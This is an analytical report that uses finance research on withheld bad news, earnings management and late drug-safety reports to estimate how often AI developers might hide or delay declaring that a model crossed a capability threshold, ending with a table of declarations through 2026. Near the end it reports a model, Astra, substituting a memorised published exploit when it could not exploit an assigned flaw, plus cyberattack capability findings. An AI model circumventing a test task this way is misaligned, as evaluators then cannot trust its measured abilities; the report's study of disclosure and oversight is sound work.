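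The Frontier Model Forum is more optimistic, and accepts a model's failure at some skill an attacker would need as evidence that the risk is low enough. Anthropic has since conceded much of the objection, writing in February 2026 that the science of evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". Collman and colleagues wanted developers to quantify their uncertainty, but Anthropic instead dropped the general requirement to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

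Even a rough estimate of how often a developer's test misses models that have crossed a threshold would make its denials easier to interpret. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of having crossed and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test detects nine in ten of the models that have crossed, a clean result reduces the chance to about 2%. If it detects only half of them, the chance is still about 11%. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how much a denial lowers the chance.

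## How much bad news do listed companies withhold, and for how long?

Nobody has counted how often AI developers learn that a model has crossed a threshold and keep quiet, because outsiders don't find out when concealment succeeds. Listed companies are the closest substitute. Their managers can also publish or withhold bad news, but audited accounts later show how the business did, so researchers can look back and see which companies had said nothing.

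### Delay inferred from share prices

Researchers can't see when a manager learned something, so Kothari, Shu and Wysocki used share prices instead in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009). They reasoned that managers may leak good news or publish it at once, but save up bad news until it reaches some limit. By the day of a formal announcement, investors would already know much of the good news but very little of the bad.

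Suppose one company receives good news worth 10% of its value, and another receives bad news worth 10% of its value. The first drops hints for several weeks, during which its shares rise by 6%, so its announcement adds only about 4%. The second says nothing until its announcement, and its shares then fall by 10%. The second announcement moves the share price more because none of its news had leaked.

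Kothari and colleagues compared how share prices reacted to good and bad news in two kinds of announcement, dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts. According to *The Effect of News*, a review of their paper, they measured cumulative abnormal returns, meaning how far a share price moved over a period beyond its normal movement. Prices reacted more to bad news than to good, and the researchers concluded that managers delay bad news on average.

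The method can't show how long managers wait. In the example, the second company's shares would fall by the same 10% whether it had withheld the news for a week or for three months. The method also can't show how many companies delay, because a few that hide a lot and many that hide a little could produce the same average. For earnings, the next scheduled results normally limit the delay to a matter of months.

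Other research supports the assumption that companies leak good news. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) describes a study of Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule that since October 2000 has barred companies from giving selected investors information before everyone else. After the rule took effect, daily price rises carried less information but daily falls carried no less, as we would expect if companies had been leaking mostly good news before the rule.

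The same study gives limits on short selling as a second possible reason why bad news is slow to reach prices. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. If outsiders who suspect trouble can't easily sell short, the share price holds up until the announcement, even if the manager has delayed nothing.

According to *The Effect of News*, Kothari and colleagues ruled out four competing explanations, but their method still depends on investors interpreting news rationally. Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2011) offer a different explanation. In their model, managers with a long-term stake in the firm disclose only very good and very bad news. Investors react more strongly to the bad news, even though managers always disclose the worst of it. A large fall in the share price therefore doesn't prove that the manager had been holding the news back.

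China's rules let researchers observe delay without relying on prices, because listed companies must schedule each quarterly report in advance but may later change the date. Zhu (2015), in *Strategic Timing of Corporate Disclosures*, studied 18,273 observations from 2006 to 2012. Managers tended to bring the date forward for good news and put it back for bad news. When an annual report and the next quarterly report both contained bad news, they tended to publish both on the same day. Bad figures can take longer to prepare for innocent reasons, but that wouldn't explain why managers bring good reports forward.

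### Companies that warn investors early

Some managers volunteer bad news. According to Billings's summary of Skinner's *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), 25% of firms about to report very bad earnings warned investors voluntarily, while only 6% of those with very good earnings announced them early. Skinner attributed the difference to managers' fear of lawsuits from shareholders who bought at too high a price.

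By these figures, 75% of firms with very bad news made no early announcement, compared with 94% of firms with very good news, so the likelihood ratio for silence is about 0.8. If the two kinds of news were equally likely to begin with, silence would lower the chance of very bad news from 50% to 44%. Silence was therefore slightly reassuring.

Skinner's result and that of Kothari and colleagues can both be true, because they measure different things. Managers can be more likely to announce news ahead of scheduled results when it is bad, and still, on average, take longer to release it. A company that warns investors a week before its results has still delayed if its managers have known for two months. Good news can also reach investors earlier through hints, without a formal announcement.

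Billings notes that the evidence that lawsuits are the reason is mixed. *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (Skinner 1997) found that voluntary disclosures were more common in quarters that led to litigation. Worse news gives managers more reason to warn and presumably also attracts more lawsuits, so this finding doesn't mean that warnings provoke lawsuits.

*Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?* (Kim, 2019) uses unusually heavy short selling as a sign that a company has hidden bad news. Companies with this sign disclosed less bad news, which suggests that managers generally withhold it. Managers withheld less when they faced a higher risk of litigation, and more when they had stronger incentives to support the share price. The method assumes that short sellers know roughly what managers know. If the short sellers are wrong, it would count a manager with no bad news to disclose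 as one who is withholding it.

### Why managers wait

Delay is usually explained by the manager's hope that something good may happen before he or she has to report. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) asked executives why they disclosed information. They said they wanted to reduce investors' uncertainty about their shares, but also to avoid setting a precedent that would be hard to maintain. Their answers supported the view that share prices drive disclosure, and gave only modest support to explanations based on debt, politics or bonuses.

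Managers may also fear for their jobs. Kothari and colleagues found that the gap between reactions to bad and good news shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure. This was puzzling because the rule only stops companies from telling some investors before others. As John Campbell, who studied the question, told the University of Georgia, a company can still delay bad news by telling no one.

Campbell and colleagues found that flaws in earlier research had exaggerated the rule's effect, and that managers kept delaying bad news after it. According to the summary in SMU School of Accountancy's *Do Career Concerns Affect the Delay of Bad News Disclosure?*, the delay disappeared among chief executives whose contracts promised them a large enough payment if they were dismissed. Companies don't give out such contracts at random, so the executives who have them may differ in other ways. But the result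 suggests that delay depends on the consequences for the person who has to announce the news, as well as for the company.

Managers also release bad news when it will stand out less. A Stanford study, described in *Peter DeMarzo* (2012), found that executives report good news quickly but hold bad news until there is a lot of other bad economic news. *The Strategic Timing of Management Earnings Forecasts* found that managers time their forecasts around scheduled economic announcements, but casts doubt on whether they benefit from investors being distracted. Releasing bad news alongside bad economic news may instead make it harder for shareholders to prove in court what caused the loss.

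*Why Even the Best Managers Are Slow to Report Bad News* (Mukherjee, Wang and Okur, 2026) describes significant delays in reporting bad news among the most valuable and highest-performing managers. Lenders and investors were more tolerant of these delays at companies whose culture showed strong integrity. That tolerance may be reasonable, but it means that the most trusted companies face the mildest consequences for delay.

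Several companies can keep quiet about the same problem, though this is probably rare. Outlook Business reports that Rogers, Schrand and Zachman looked for tacit collusion to withhold bad news affecting a whole industry. They identified only 11 to 18 cases among 735 combinations of industry and year, but the most successful collusion would also be the hardest to detect. Two years later, some of the industries identified had slower sales growth and larger write-offs, so this kind of news may stay hidden for much longer than a quarter.

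### When investors can check

In the United States, managers choose whether to publish earnings forecasts. This makes the American evidence harder to interpret, because the companies that publish may be the ones doing well. In Japan, stock exchange rules lead almost every listed company to publish a forecast for the coming year along with its results. A company must revise the forecast if its expected sales change by at least 10% or its expected earnings by at least 30%.

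*Do managers really disclose bad news early?* (Iwasaki, Otomasa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the American test on 18,053 Japanese forecasts from 2009 to 2022 and found the opposite pattern, with prices reacting less to downward revisions than to upward ones. This suggests that Japanese managers disclose bad news early. The pattern was stronger at companies where investors had high expectations at the start of the year.

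Iwasaki and colleagues give two reasons. The duty to revise a forecast leaves managers less time to hope for better news, and published forecasts make it easier for investors to notice that something is missing. The study can't separate the two effects. A less flattering explanation is that Japanese managers tend to start the year with optimistic forecasts. Investors who know this would expect some downward revisions and react less to them, even if they came late.

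Outside information, even if unreliable, can make it harder for a manager to claim ignorance. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023), a theoretical paper, separates the effect of outside news on what investors think the company is worth from its effect on how likely they think it is that the manager already knows. A press report that an AI developer has tested an unreleased model would have the second effect even if it gave no results.

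### How to estimate what managers hide

Price reactions can suggest that managers delay bad news, but they can't show how many silent managers have undisclosed information. Researchers estimate this with structural models. They write down a theory of how managers decide what to disclose, work out what pattern of forecasts and earnings it would produce for different values of its main unknown quantities, and choose the values that best fit the real data.

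Companies' later earnings help show how many silent managers were hiding bad news. If silent managers knew nothing, their companies' earnings should on average roughly match investors' expectations. If some were hiding bad news, the average should be lower. Suppose silent companies' earnings average 2.4% below expectations, and the model implies that hidden bad news averages 10% below. Then about 24% of the silent managers were hiding something. If hidden bad news averaged only 5% below, the same shortfall would imply 48%. Nobody directly observes the average size of hidden bad news, so the estimate depends on the model.

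In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic applied a model of this kind to annual earnings forecasts. The model builds on Dye's idea that a manager may have nothing to disclose, and adds that a manager who is uninformed one year is likely to be uninformed the next. They estimate that managers face some obstacle to disclosure 35% of the time, and that informed managers withhold what they know 17% of the time.

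Out of 1,000 managers, then, 350 can't disclose anything. Of the other 650, about 110 choose to stay silent and 540 disclose. So 110 of the 460 silent managers, or 24%, are hiding something, which matches the figure Bertomeu and colleagues report. Withholding increases investors' uncertainty about earnings by only 3%.

An earlier version of the paper, by Ma, Bertomeu and Marinovic, used quarterly guidance and gave ranges. The table shows the least and the most hiding that can result from combining the ends of those ranges.

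| | Annual forecasts | Quarterly guidance, least hiding | Quarterly guidance, most hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who face an obstacle to disclosure | 35% | 46% | 30% |
| Other managers who withhold | 17% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| All managers who stay silent | 46% | 48% | 44% |
| Silent managers who are hiding something | 24% | 5% | 33% |

Even the highest of these figures is below what simple theory predicts. If 65% of managers are informed, Jung and Kwon's model implies that 59% of all managers stay silent and that 41% of the silent ones are withholding information. The gap may exist because many managers don't behave as the theory assumes. When Ma and colleagues tested individual firms, they rejected the hypothesis that the firm reports strategically for between a third and two thirds of them.

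"Obstacles" include managers knowing nothing and managers being unable to disclose for reasons unrelated to the news, such as legal advice. The model counts silence as withholding only when there is no obstacle. If some of the legal advice was itself a way of avoiding bad publicity, the 17% is too low.

A newer estimate, in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), challenges the theory behind these figures. In its model, the cost of disclosing varies unpredictably, so managers sometimes withhold good news because the cost outweighs the benefit. Its forecast data show that managers often withheld slightly good news, which a model based only on missing information can't explain. When earnings matched expectations, a manager was more likely to stay silent than to publish a forecast.

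The paper also estimates the value investors put on silence, using only how often managers disclose and the average news they disclose. Surprises should average zero across all companies, so if 60% of companies disclosed and their news averaged +2, for example, the silent 40% would have to average −3. The paper's estimate is just below zero and small compared with the usual variation in earnings. Investors should therefore mark silent companies down only a little, because many of them have no terrible news to hide.

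### Silence over several years

Companies that stay silent one year often stay silent the next. This could be because their managers remain uninformed, as Bertomeu and colleagues assume, or because investors' opinions change slowly. If investors think well of a company, they don't mark it down much for silence, so its manager has less reason to speak. *Disclosure Dynamics and Investor Learning* estimates that if investors already knew how profitable each company was, decisions about whether to publish a forecast would be 17–27% less persistent, and about 24% of firms would have made a different choice. A model that ignores investors' opinions could assume a manager is uninformed when the company is silent because investors already think well of it.

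Grubb's *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* shows how people can benefit from a reputation for saying little. If they conceal some good news along with the bad, their silence looks less suspicious at other times. Grubb applies the idea to Google's refusal to give quarterly earnings guidance and to Tony Blair's refusal to say whether his son had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. If an AI developer never published evidence about its models' dangerous capabilities, its silence in any one case would likewise look less suspicious, and an outsider could learn very little from it.

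Investors react when a company stops disclosing. In *Is Silence Golden?*, Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal studied 96 firms that publicly stopped giving quarterly earnings guidance between October 2000 and January 2006. The firms' shares fell by an average of 4.8% over the three days around the announcement. These firms had already been performing poorly, so investors may have been reacting partly to confirmation of what they suspected. Still, the drop supports the idea that silence is most revealing when a company has regularly disclosed before.

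*The Timing and Frequency of Corporate Disclosures* (Marinovic and Varas, 2014) models a company for which disclosure is costly, and finds that it settles into a regular pattern of disclosure even without a law requiring one. If the company then misses an expected disclosure, its share price falls sharply. Between the expected dates, it may withhold even good news, so its silence then is weak evidence of bad news.

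*Voluntary Disclosure with Evolving News* (Aghamolla and An, 2019) models a manager who sometimes discloses news that lowers the share price now, because doing so makes withholding news later more attractive. On this theory, one frank declaration by an AI developer is weaker evidence about its next decision than it seems.

### What carries over to AI developers

The studies of listed companies depend on audited earnings, which later show what managers could have disclosed. AI has no equivalent. If a developer conceals that a model has crossed a capability threshold, no accounts will reveal it two months later, and even reviewers with internal data, such as METR, may be unable to determine whether it did. Researchers could find some undisclosed crossings by testing old models again with better methods and comparing the results with what the developers said at release, but this would not show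 which crossings the developers had missed and which they had hidden.

Researchers also couldn't estimate much by fitting a structural model to AI developers' threshold decisions. Iwasaki and colleagues had more than 18,000 forecasts in the same format. A handful of AI developers make a few threshold decisions a year, under definitions that differ between companies and change over time.

Some AI developers belong to listed companies, such as Alphabet and Meta, and Anthropic has published a prospectus for its own share offering. But audited accounts cover revenue and costs, and a company can report both correctly without mentioning what an unreleased model can do. Its share price would also be a poor measure of alarm, since investors may welcome news that a model has crossed a threshold in cyberattack or AI research. The evidence on delayed bad news therefore applies best to thresholds for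 biological weapons.

AI developers also have fewer reporting deadlines than listed companies. Anthropic's regular risk reports are the closest equivalent to scheduled earnings reports, but Anthropic sets the rules for them. OpenAI publishes its results with major releases, and it decides when to release. If developers announced the dates of their system cards in advance, outsiders could at least see when one was late, as they can with quarterly reports in China.

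Managers wait in the hope that earnings will recover before the next report. An AI model doesn't normally lose a dangerous ability, but its developer's position can improve. The developer's safeguards may be ready in a few weeks, or a rival may declare first and make the developer's own declaration less conspicuous. A developer has most reason to delay when it expects such a change soon, so some of its silences are likely to be short.

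The general findings about managers' motives probably apply to AI developers too. Managers delay bad news less when outsiders can detect the problem, and more when announcing it threatens their own careers. This may suggest that it matters who inside an AI developer has to declare that a threshold has been crossed, and what happens to them afterwards.

The numbers apply much less well to AI developers. The 17% covers all informed managers, many of whom have good news they are happy to publish, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that a developer would hide a crossing. If only managers with bad news withhold, and half of informed managers have bad news, then 34% of those with bad news withhold it. Skinner's figures are a better guide for very bad news. If 35% of firms with such news couldn't have warned anyone, as Bertomeu and colleagues estimate for managers in general, then 65 in every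 100 could have warned and 25 did, which is about 38% of those that could.

That figure is rough because it combines different companies and periods, and because firms with very bad news may be better or worse informed than average. It also comes from managers who face shareholder lawsuits and will soon have to publish the bad results anyway. Most AI developers face less of that pressure when they cross a threshold, but they have published frameworks describing what they will do, and they employ many people who might object or leak if they didn't do it. The chance that a developer discloses a threshold it knows it has crossed could be above or below 38%, but the financial evidence doesn't support assuming that disclosure is almost certain.

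## What do firms do when crossing a reporting line is costly?

A developer has few duties below a capability threshold and heavy ones above it, whereas most bad news about a company is a matter of degree. Companies face similar thresholds elsewhere, such as zero profit, the limits in their loan agreements and the legal definition of a hazard they must report. A firm close to one of these thresholds can keep quiet, but it can also change what it does to avoid crossing, or adjust its figures so that it seems not to have crossed.

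### Too few small losses

In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) showed that unusually few firms report small losses and unusually many report small profits. If firms didn't try to avoid losses, the two should be about equally common. They found the same pattern in year-to-year changes, with too few small falls in earnings and too many small rises. They concluded that firms manage their earnings to avoid reporting losses and declines, partly through cash flow and partly through working capital, which includes stock and unpaid bills.

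Firms inflate their earnings to avoid reporting a loss mainly when the loss is small. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, explain that the benefit of reaching a profit is fixed, while the cost of reaching it rises with the size of the loss. Suppose reporting a profit is worth £6 million to a company because lenders and suppliers offer better terms, and each £1 million it adds to its earnings costs it £2 million later. A company with a £2 million loss will pay £4 million to erase it, but one with a £5 million loss would have to pay £10 million, so it reports the loss. The missing firms therefore come from a narrow range just below zero, which is why researchers can see the gap.

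*Loss aversion and the zero-earnings discontinuity* (de la Rosa and Niebuhr, 2019) gives a later idea of how many firms move from a small loss to a small profit. It used 189,598 quarterly results from listed American companies between 1985 and 2018, fitting a smooth curve to the results away from zero to estimate how many should have been close to zero. Companies reported 2,579 fewer losses of up to 1% of assets than the curve implied, a shortfall of about 28%. They also reported 2,202 more small profits than expected, roughly one in seven of all the small profits reported.

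The two numbers don't match, and de la Rosa and Niebuhr suggest that some firms pushed their reported earnings further into profit. Others may have given up on reaching zero and reported a larger loss, which would let them report higher earnings later.

### Is the gap evidence of manipulation?

Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argue that researchers may have produced the gap themselves. To compare large and small companies, researchers often divide earnings by market value, and investors tend to value loss-making companies less. Suppose one company earns £1 million and is worth £50 million, while another loses £1 million and is worth £20 million. The profit becomes 2% and the loss becomes 5%, so the division moves the loss further from zero and leaves a gap just below zero. Sample selection can have a similar effect. Studies that cover only companies followed by analysts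 may leave out more small losses than small profits. Durtschi and Easton conclude that the shape of the chart isn't in itself evidence of manipulation.

Burgstahler and Chuk reply that Durtschi and Easton showed only that the gap disappears under a different method, not that the original method created it. One of the alternative methods used the same width of earnings band for every company, although the median company was worth about $2 billion in the largest quarter of Burgstahler and Chuk's sample and $7.5 million in the smallest. A band that suits the small company is far too narrow for the large one. When Burgstahler and Chuk adjusted the bands for company size, without dividing the earnings by anything, the gap returned in the three larger groups, and the result for the smallest was inconclusive.

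They also cite research in which the gap disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that tightened financial reporting. The quirks of method that Durtschi and Easton describe did not change in 2002, but the incentives did. This seems to be the best evidence that firms were responding to the line. (Burgstahler and Chuk also mention a survey in which 99.4% of finance chiefs believed that at least some firms manage earnings, but one such firm would be enough to make that true.)

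Firms can respond to a reporting line without cheating. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, looked for manipulation in accruals, the parts of earnings that depend on estimates and are therefore the easiest to adjust. Firms with small profits had unusually high accruals, but so did firms with small losses. The test may have been too weak to detect a difference between the two groups, or managers and staff may work harder when a clear goal is within reach. De la Rosa and Niebuhr mention that marathon times, which nobody thinks are falsified, also bunch just under each hour.

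Investors seem to know that firms adjust their figures to avoid reporting a small loss. De la Rosa and Niebuhr found that share prices respond less to earnings at or just above zero than to earnings further away, and that reaching zero brings no obvious gain in the share price. Managers may still adjust their figures because investors dislike a loss more than they like a profit of the same size. In their model, even investors who understand the practice can't work out the true earnings of a firm near zero, because honest firms and firms that have shifted their figures report the same numbers.

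### Limits in loan agreements

A loan covenant is a borrower's promise to keep some financial measure, such as its debt relative to its earnings, within a limit. Covenants are a closer parallel to capability thresholds than zero profit is, because crossing the limit gives the lender a say in how the company is run. Lenders rarely demand their money back after a violation, but Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that more chief executives lost their jobs immediately afterward and that companies cut acquisitions, investment and debt. So the person who decides how to report the figures may lose their job if the company crosses the limit.

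Researchers can measure how close each borrower is to breaking a loan limit, then check whether unusually few fall just past it. Dichev and Skinner (2002) did this in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, using a large database of private loans that recorded the actual covenants. They found clear support for the idea that managers act to avoid violations.

Twenty years later, Bordeman and Demerjian (2022) repeated the study in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?* and got similar results, though these were sensitive to the width of the chart's bands. Wide bands can hide a gap, while narrow bands contain so few loans that a gap can appear by chance. The result also held for the full 2000–2019 period, but they found no support for it in the most common type of covenant. Avoidance is therefore real but not universal, even where a contract specifies the penalty.

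Borrowers can often see a covenant violation coming. Companies write most about future trouble with their covenants in the quarter before a violation, and a company that expresses such concern is much more likely than others to violate a covenant in the next quarter. By the same reasoning, the growing qualifications in Anthropic's denials about its AI research threshold should count as evidence about whether the company was approaching that threshold.

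### Cyberattacks that companies hid

A company may be able to hide a cyberattack for good, unlike its earnings, which have to appear in its accounts. American rules require listed companies to disclose attacks that materially damage their business. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, describes a comparison of attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that outsiders revealed. For many of these, records show when the company first learned of the attack, so the researchers could tell whether it had withheld the news or hadn't known, which most research on withheld news can't do.

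The sample was 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases, the company had known about the attack for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider revealed it. In the other 86, an outsider revealed the attack and the company treated it as immaterial. Companies had no duty to disclose immaterial attacks.

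Share prices fell by an average of 0.7% in the month after a company disclosed a cyberattack, and by 3.6% in the month after an outsider revealed one that the company had hidden. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies hide the more severe attacks, as Dye's model predicts. They think companies probably stay silent because they fear lawsuits, which follow almost every disclosure, though the usual excuse is that the attack was immaterial.

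They also estimate how suspicious investors have to be before a manager will disclose. If the losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the maximum is twice the average, or 1.44%. A manager facing a loss of that size has no preference between disclosing and hiding if investors have already marked the silent company down by 1.44%. Since hidden attacks cost 3.56% on average, this happens when investors put the chance of a hidden attack at

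$$\frac{2 \times 0.72}{3.56} \approx 0.40$$

If investors are less suspicious than that, companies do better by staying silent. This rough figure rises to 69% if it is based on companies' own estimates of the damage instead of changes in share price, but only 32 companies in the two groups gave such estimates. It could be as low as 20% if losses aren't spread evenly.

There are two reasons to doubt that companies hide mainly their worst attacks. Large attacks are probably harder to keep secret, so the hidden attacks that came to light may be worse than those that never did. The result also depends on separating the "immaterial" attacks, after which share prices rose by an average of 0.27% over the first few days, from the hidden ones, after which they fell by an average of 1.47%. When the two groups are combined, the average for all 133 attacks that outsiders revealed is a fall of about 0.3%,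 almost the same as for the attacks that companies disclosed. Companies seem to have kept quiet about their mildest attacks as well as some of their worst, so investors could infer little about severity from silence alone.

Part of the price fall may also be punishment for hiding the attack. Among companies that reported their damage, hiding an attack was associated with an additional fall of about 2.3% that the damage did not explain.

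Excluding immaterial attacks, companies disclosed 143 of the 190 known cases, or 75%. The true rate is lower if outsiders discover only some of the attacks that companies hide.

| Chance that outsiders discover a hidden attack | Attacks hidden in total | Share of attacks that companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47 | 75% |
| 50% | 94 | 60% |
| 25% | 188 | 43% |
| 10% | 470 | 23% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The 38% rate estimated earlier for very bad earnings news would fit if outsiders discover about one in five hidden attacks.

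Companies that hid attacks had an average of about 10 analysts following them, compared with 14 for companies that disclosed. They also had many more reported weaknesses in their financial controls. Of the companies that hid attacks, 9% were in high-technology industries, compared with 22% of those that disclosed. Amir and colleagues suggest that technology firms face more lawsuits, though these firms may also just detect and fix attacks faster.

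Clear reporting rules seem to help. In a later study described by the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the same researchers found that managers were less likely to trade shares on their knowledge of an attack when state law clearly required them to report it than when disclosure depended on their own judgement. The study measured insider trading, so it is only indirect evidence about silence. But most capability thresholds leave at least as much to the firm's judgement as the word "material" does.

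### Side effects reported late

Drug makers have a clearer reporting rule than companies that suffer cyberattacks. If a manufacturer learns that a patient taking its drug had a serious reaction not listed on the label, it must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) measured how often manufacturers met this deadline.

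Researchers used more than 1.6 million first reports of adverse drug events that the FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014. According to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015), 160,383 of the reports (9.94%) were late. Of the late reports, 40,464 concerned patients who had died.

Drug manufacturers were slower to send reports that involved a patient's death than other reports, according to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015), written for Stanford's business school. About 12% of the reports of deaths were late, compared with about 9% of the others. Manufacturers took between 16 and 90 days to send 6.4% of the reports of deaths and 5.2% of the others, and more than 90 days to send almost 6% and 4%, respectively. The difference was proportionally larger for the longest delays.

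One innocent explanation is that manufacturers spend longer checking reports of deaths. Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Some Adverse Events Not Reported in Regulated Time Frame To FDA*, accepts this possibility but notes that the rule requires companies to report first and investigate afterwards. Longer checks also don't explain delays of many months very well. Enforcement was weak, and the editor of the journal that published the study pointed out that no company had been disciplined for reporting late, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*.

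The 90% of reports that arrived on time may overstate how well manufacturers comply. A manufacturer can avoid the deadline by classifying a reaction as not serious, or push it back by recording a later date for when it learned of the reaction. The FDA has sent companies warning letters about both practices. The data also leave out reports that manufacturers never sent.

Some companies have hidden evidence altogether. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*, a review of drugs with severe side effects, mentions three manufacturers that paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to inform the FDA and doctors. In another case, lawyers discovered in 2010 that a manufacturer's 1993 report had identified fibrosis, a kind of scarring, in mice given its drug. The review shows that concealment can last 17 years, but it can't show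 how common concealment is because it covers only drugs that turned out to be dangerous.

Reports arrive sooner once a danger is public. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* compares reports about three drugs before and after the FDA issued its own advice about them. The median time between a patient's reaction and the FDA receiving a report fell from 328 days to 16 for the antibiotic telithromycin, and by more than half for the other two. These times include delays by patients and doctors, so manufacturers may not be responsible for all of the original delay or all of the improvement.

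### Signs to look for in AI

An estimate just under a capability threshold, such as 1.97 for the pace of AI progress at Anthropic against a line of 2, is the most obvious warning sign, but a single one is weak evidence that anyone adjusted it. Even in corporate earnings, a smooth distribution would account for about six in seven small profits. Ordinary error matters more, because when an honest estimate falls just under the line, the true value is almost as likely to be above the line as below it.

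AI developers also differ from companies near zero profit because AI models mostly get better over time. A company can make a small profit every year, but a developer whose models improve steadily will come close to each threshold and then cross it. Several successive models that all stayed just below the same threshold while improving on everything else would be more suspicious than a single model just below it.

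If a developer holds a model back to keep it below a threshold, for example by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, the threshold is working. An outsider therefore needs to know whether the developer changed the model or only its estimate of what the model can do. A change to the model should show up in other tests of the same ability, including tests that the developer didn't design.

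A developer can also change what counts as a crossing. Drug makers can't rewrite the FDA's rule, so those that want to avoid it have to misclassify individual cases. AI developers can rewrite their own rules or misclassify cases. Dated versions of a framework make changes in wording easy to find, but changes in classification are harder to see. For example, a developer might decide differently about which models an assessment covers, which results count, or whether an alarming result was a fault in the test. Timing matters most, because a change made while a model is near the line deserves more suspicion than the same change made a year earlier.

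The drug reports suggest that firms report much of their bad news late rather than never, and that they take longest to report the worst news. Checking whether this is true of AI developers requires knowing when a developer reached its conclusion and when it published it. OpenAI gave both dates for its first announcement about Astra, which it made a day after reaching its conclusion. Developers seldom say when they reached a conclusion, and outsiders can't measure the delay without that date.

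AI developers probably won't match the drug makers' 90%. Drug makers have a legal deadline, and doctors and patients can report directly to the FDA. A single drug report is also routine and inexpensive, whereas declaring that a threshold has been crossed can delay an AI company's main product.

There are too few AI developers for outsiders to run the statistical test for bunching. Suppose honest developers would report half of their models close to a threshold as below it, but developers actually misreport 28% of the crossings as below it, as companies seem to do with small losses. They would then report 64% of the models close to the threshold as below it. A test at the usual 5% level would need about 80 such models to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. With only four such models, honest developers would report all of them as below the threshold one time in sixteen by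 chance.

More cases wouldn't solve the problem on their own. Earnings are all in dollars and have the same line at zero, while each developer has its own thresholds, most of them not numerical. Researchers also have no smooth curve from which to estimate how many models would be close to a threshold if nobody were avoiding it. And even with thousands of companies, as Burgstahler and Chuk acknowledge, a gap shows that some firms managed their earnings, but not which ones. To find out whether a particular developer has adjusted its estimate, an outsider would learn more from earlier drafts of the estimate and the reasons for each revision.

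## When have AI developers declared a threshold crossed, and what followed?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both declared capability thresholds crossed, at first mostly as a precaution and more recently because they found that a model had crossed one. Google DeepMind has issued alerts instead. It sets an alert level below each of its thresholds, and a model that reaches that level is close enough to the threshold for the company to start preparing, but may not have crossed it. The table lists the main statements since 2025 and leaves out most repeats for later models.

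| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Precautionary? | Safeguards at the time | Days until release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Lower biological threshold | Yes | ASL-3 protections, used for the first time | 0 |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyberattack | Alert only | Preparing a response | Already in preview |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Yes | Safeguards for a High rating | 0 |
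| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biological and similar weapons | Alert only | Extra precautions | 0 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyberattack | Yes | Safeguards for a High rating | 0 |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cyberattack | Yes | Not ready; OpenAI paused some internal work | 27 |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cyberattack | No | Ready, in OpenAI's judgement | 2 |
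| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, the company as a whole | AI research | No, but partly a forecast | Not tied to a model | Not tied to a model |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | High, AI self-improvement | No | Closer monitoring and alignment checks | 0 |

The developers released every model in the table, and the longest wait was 27 days. A model that a developer quietly shelved would not appear here, so the table can't show how often a threshold has prevented a release.

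OpenAI soon extended its High rating for cyberattack from a specialist programming model to its general-purpose models. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first of these with safeguards for that level. By 9 July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in a new family, including Luna, the cheapest to run, as High for both cyberattack and biology.

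The Critical rating spread faster. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI also rated both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cyberattack. It launched them the day it published their system card, without the four weeks of public warning and delay that came with the first Critical rating. We would expect this if most of the burden comes from building safeguards for the first time.

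### How strong was the evidence about Astra?

OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical rested on judgement as well as scores. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have remembered some of the answers. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

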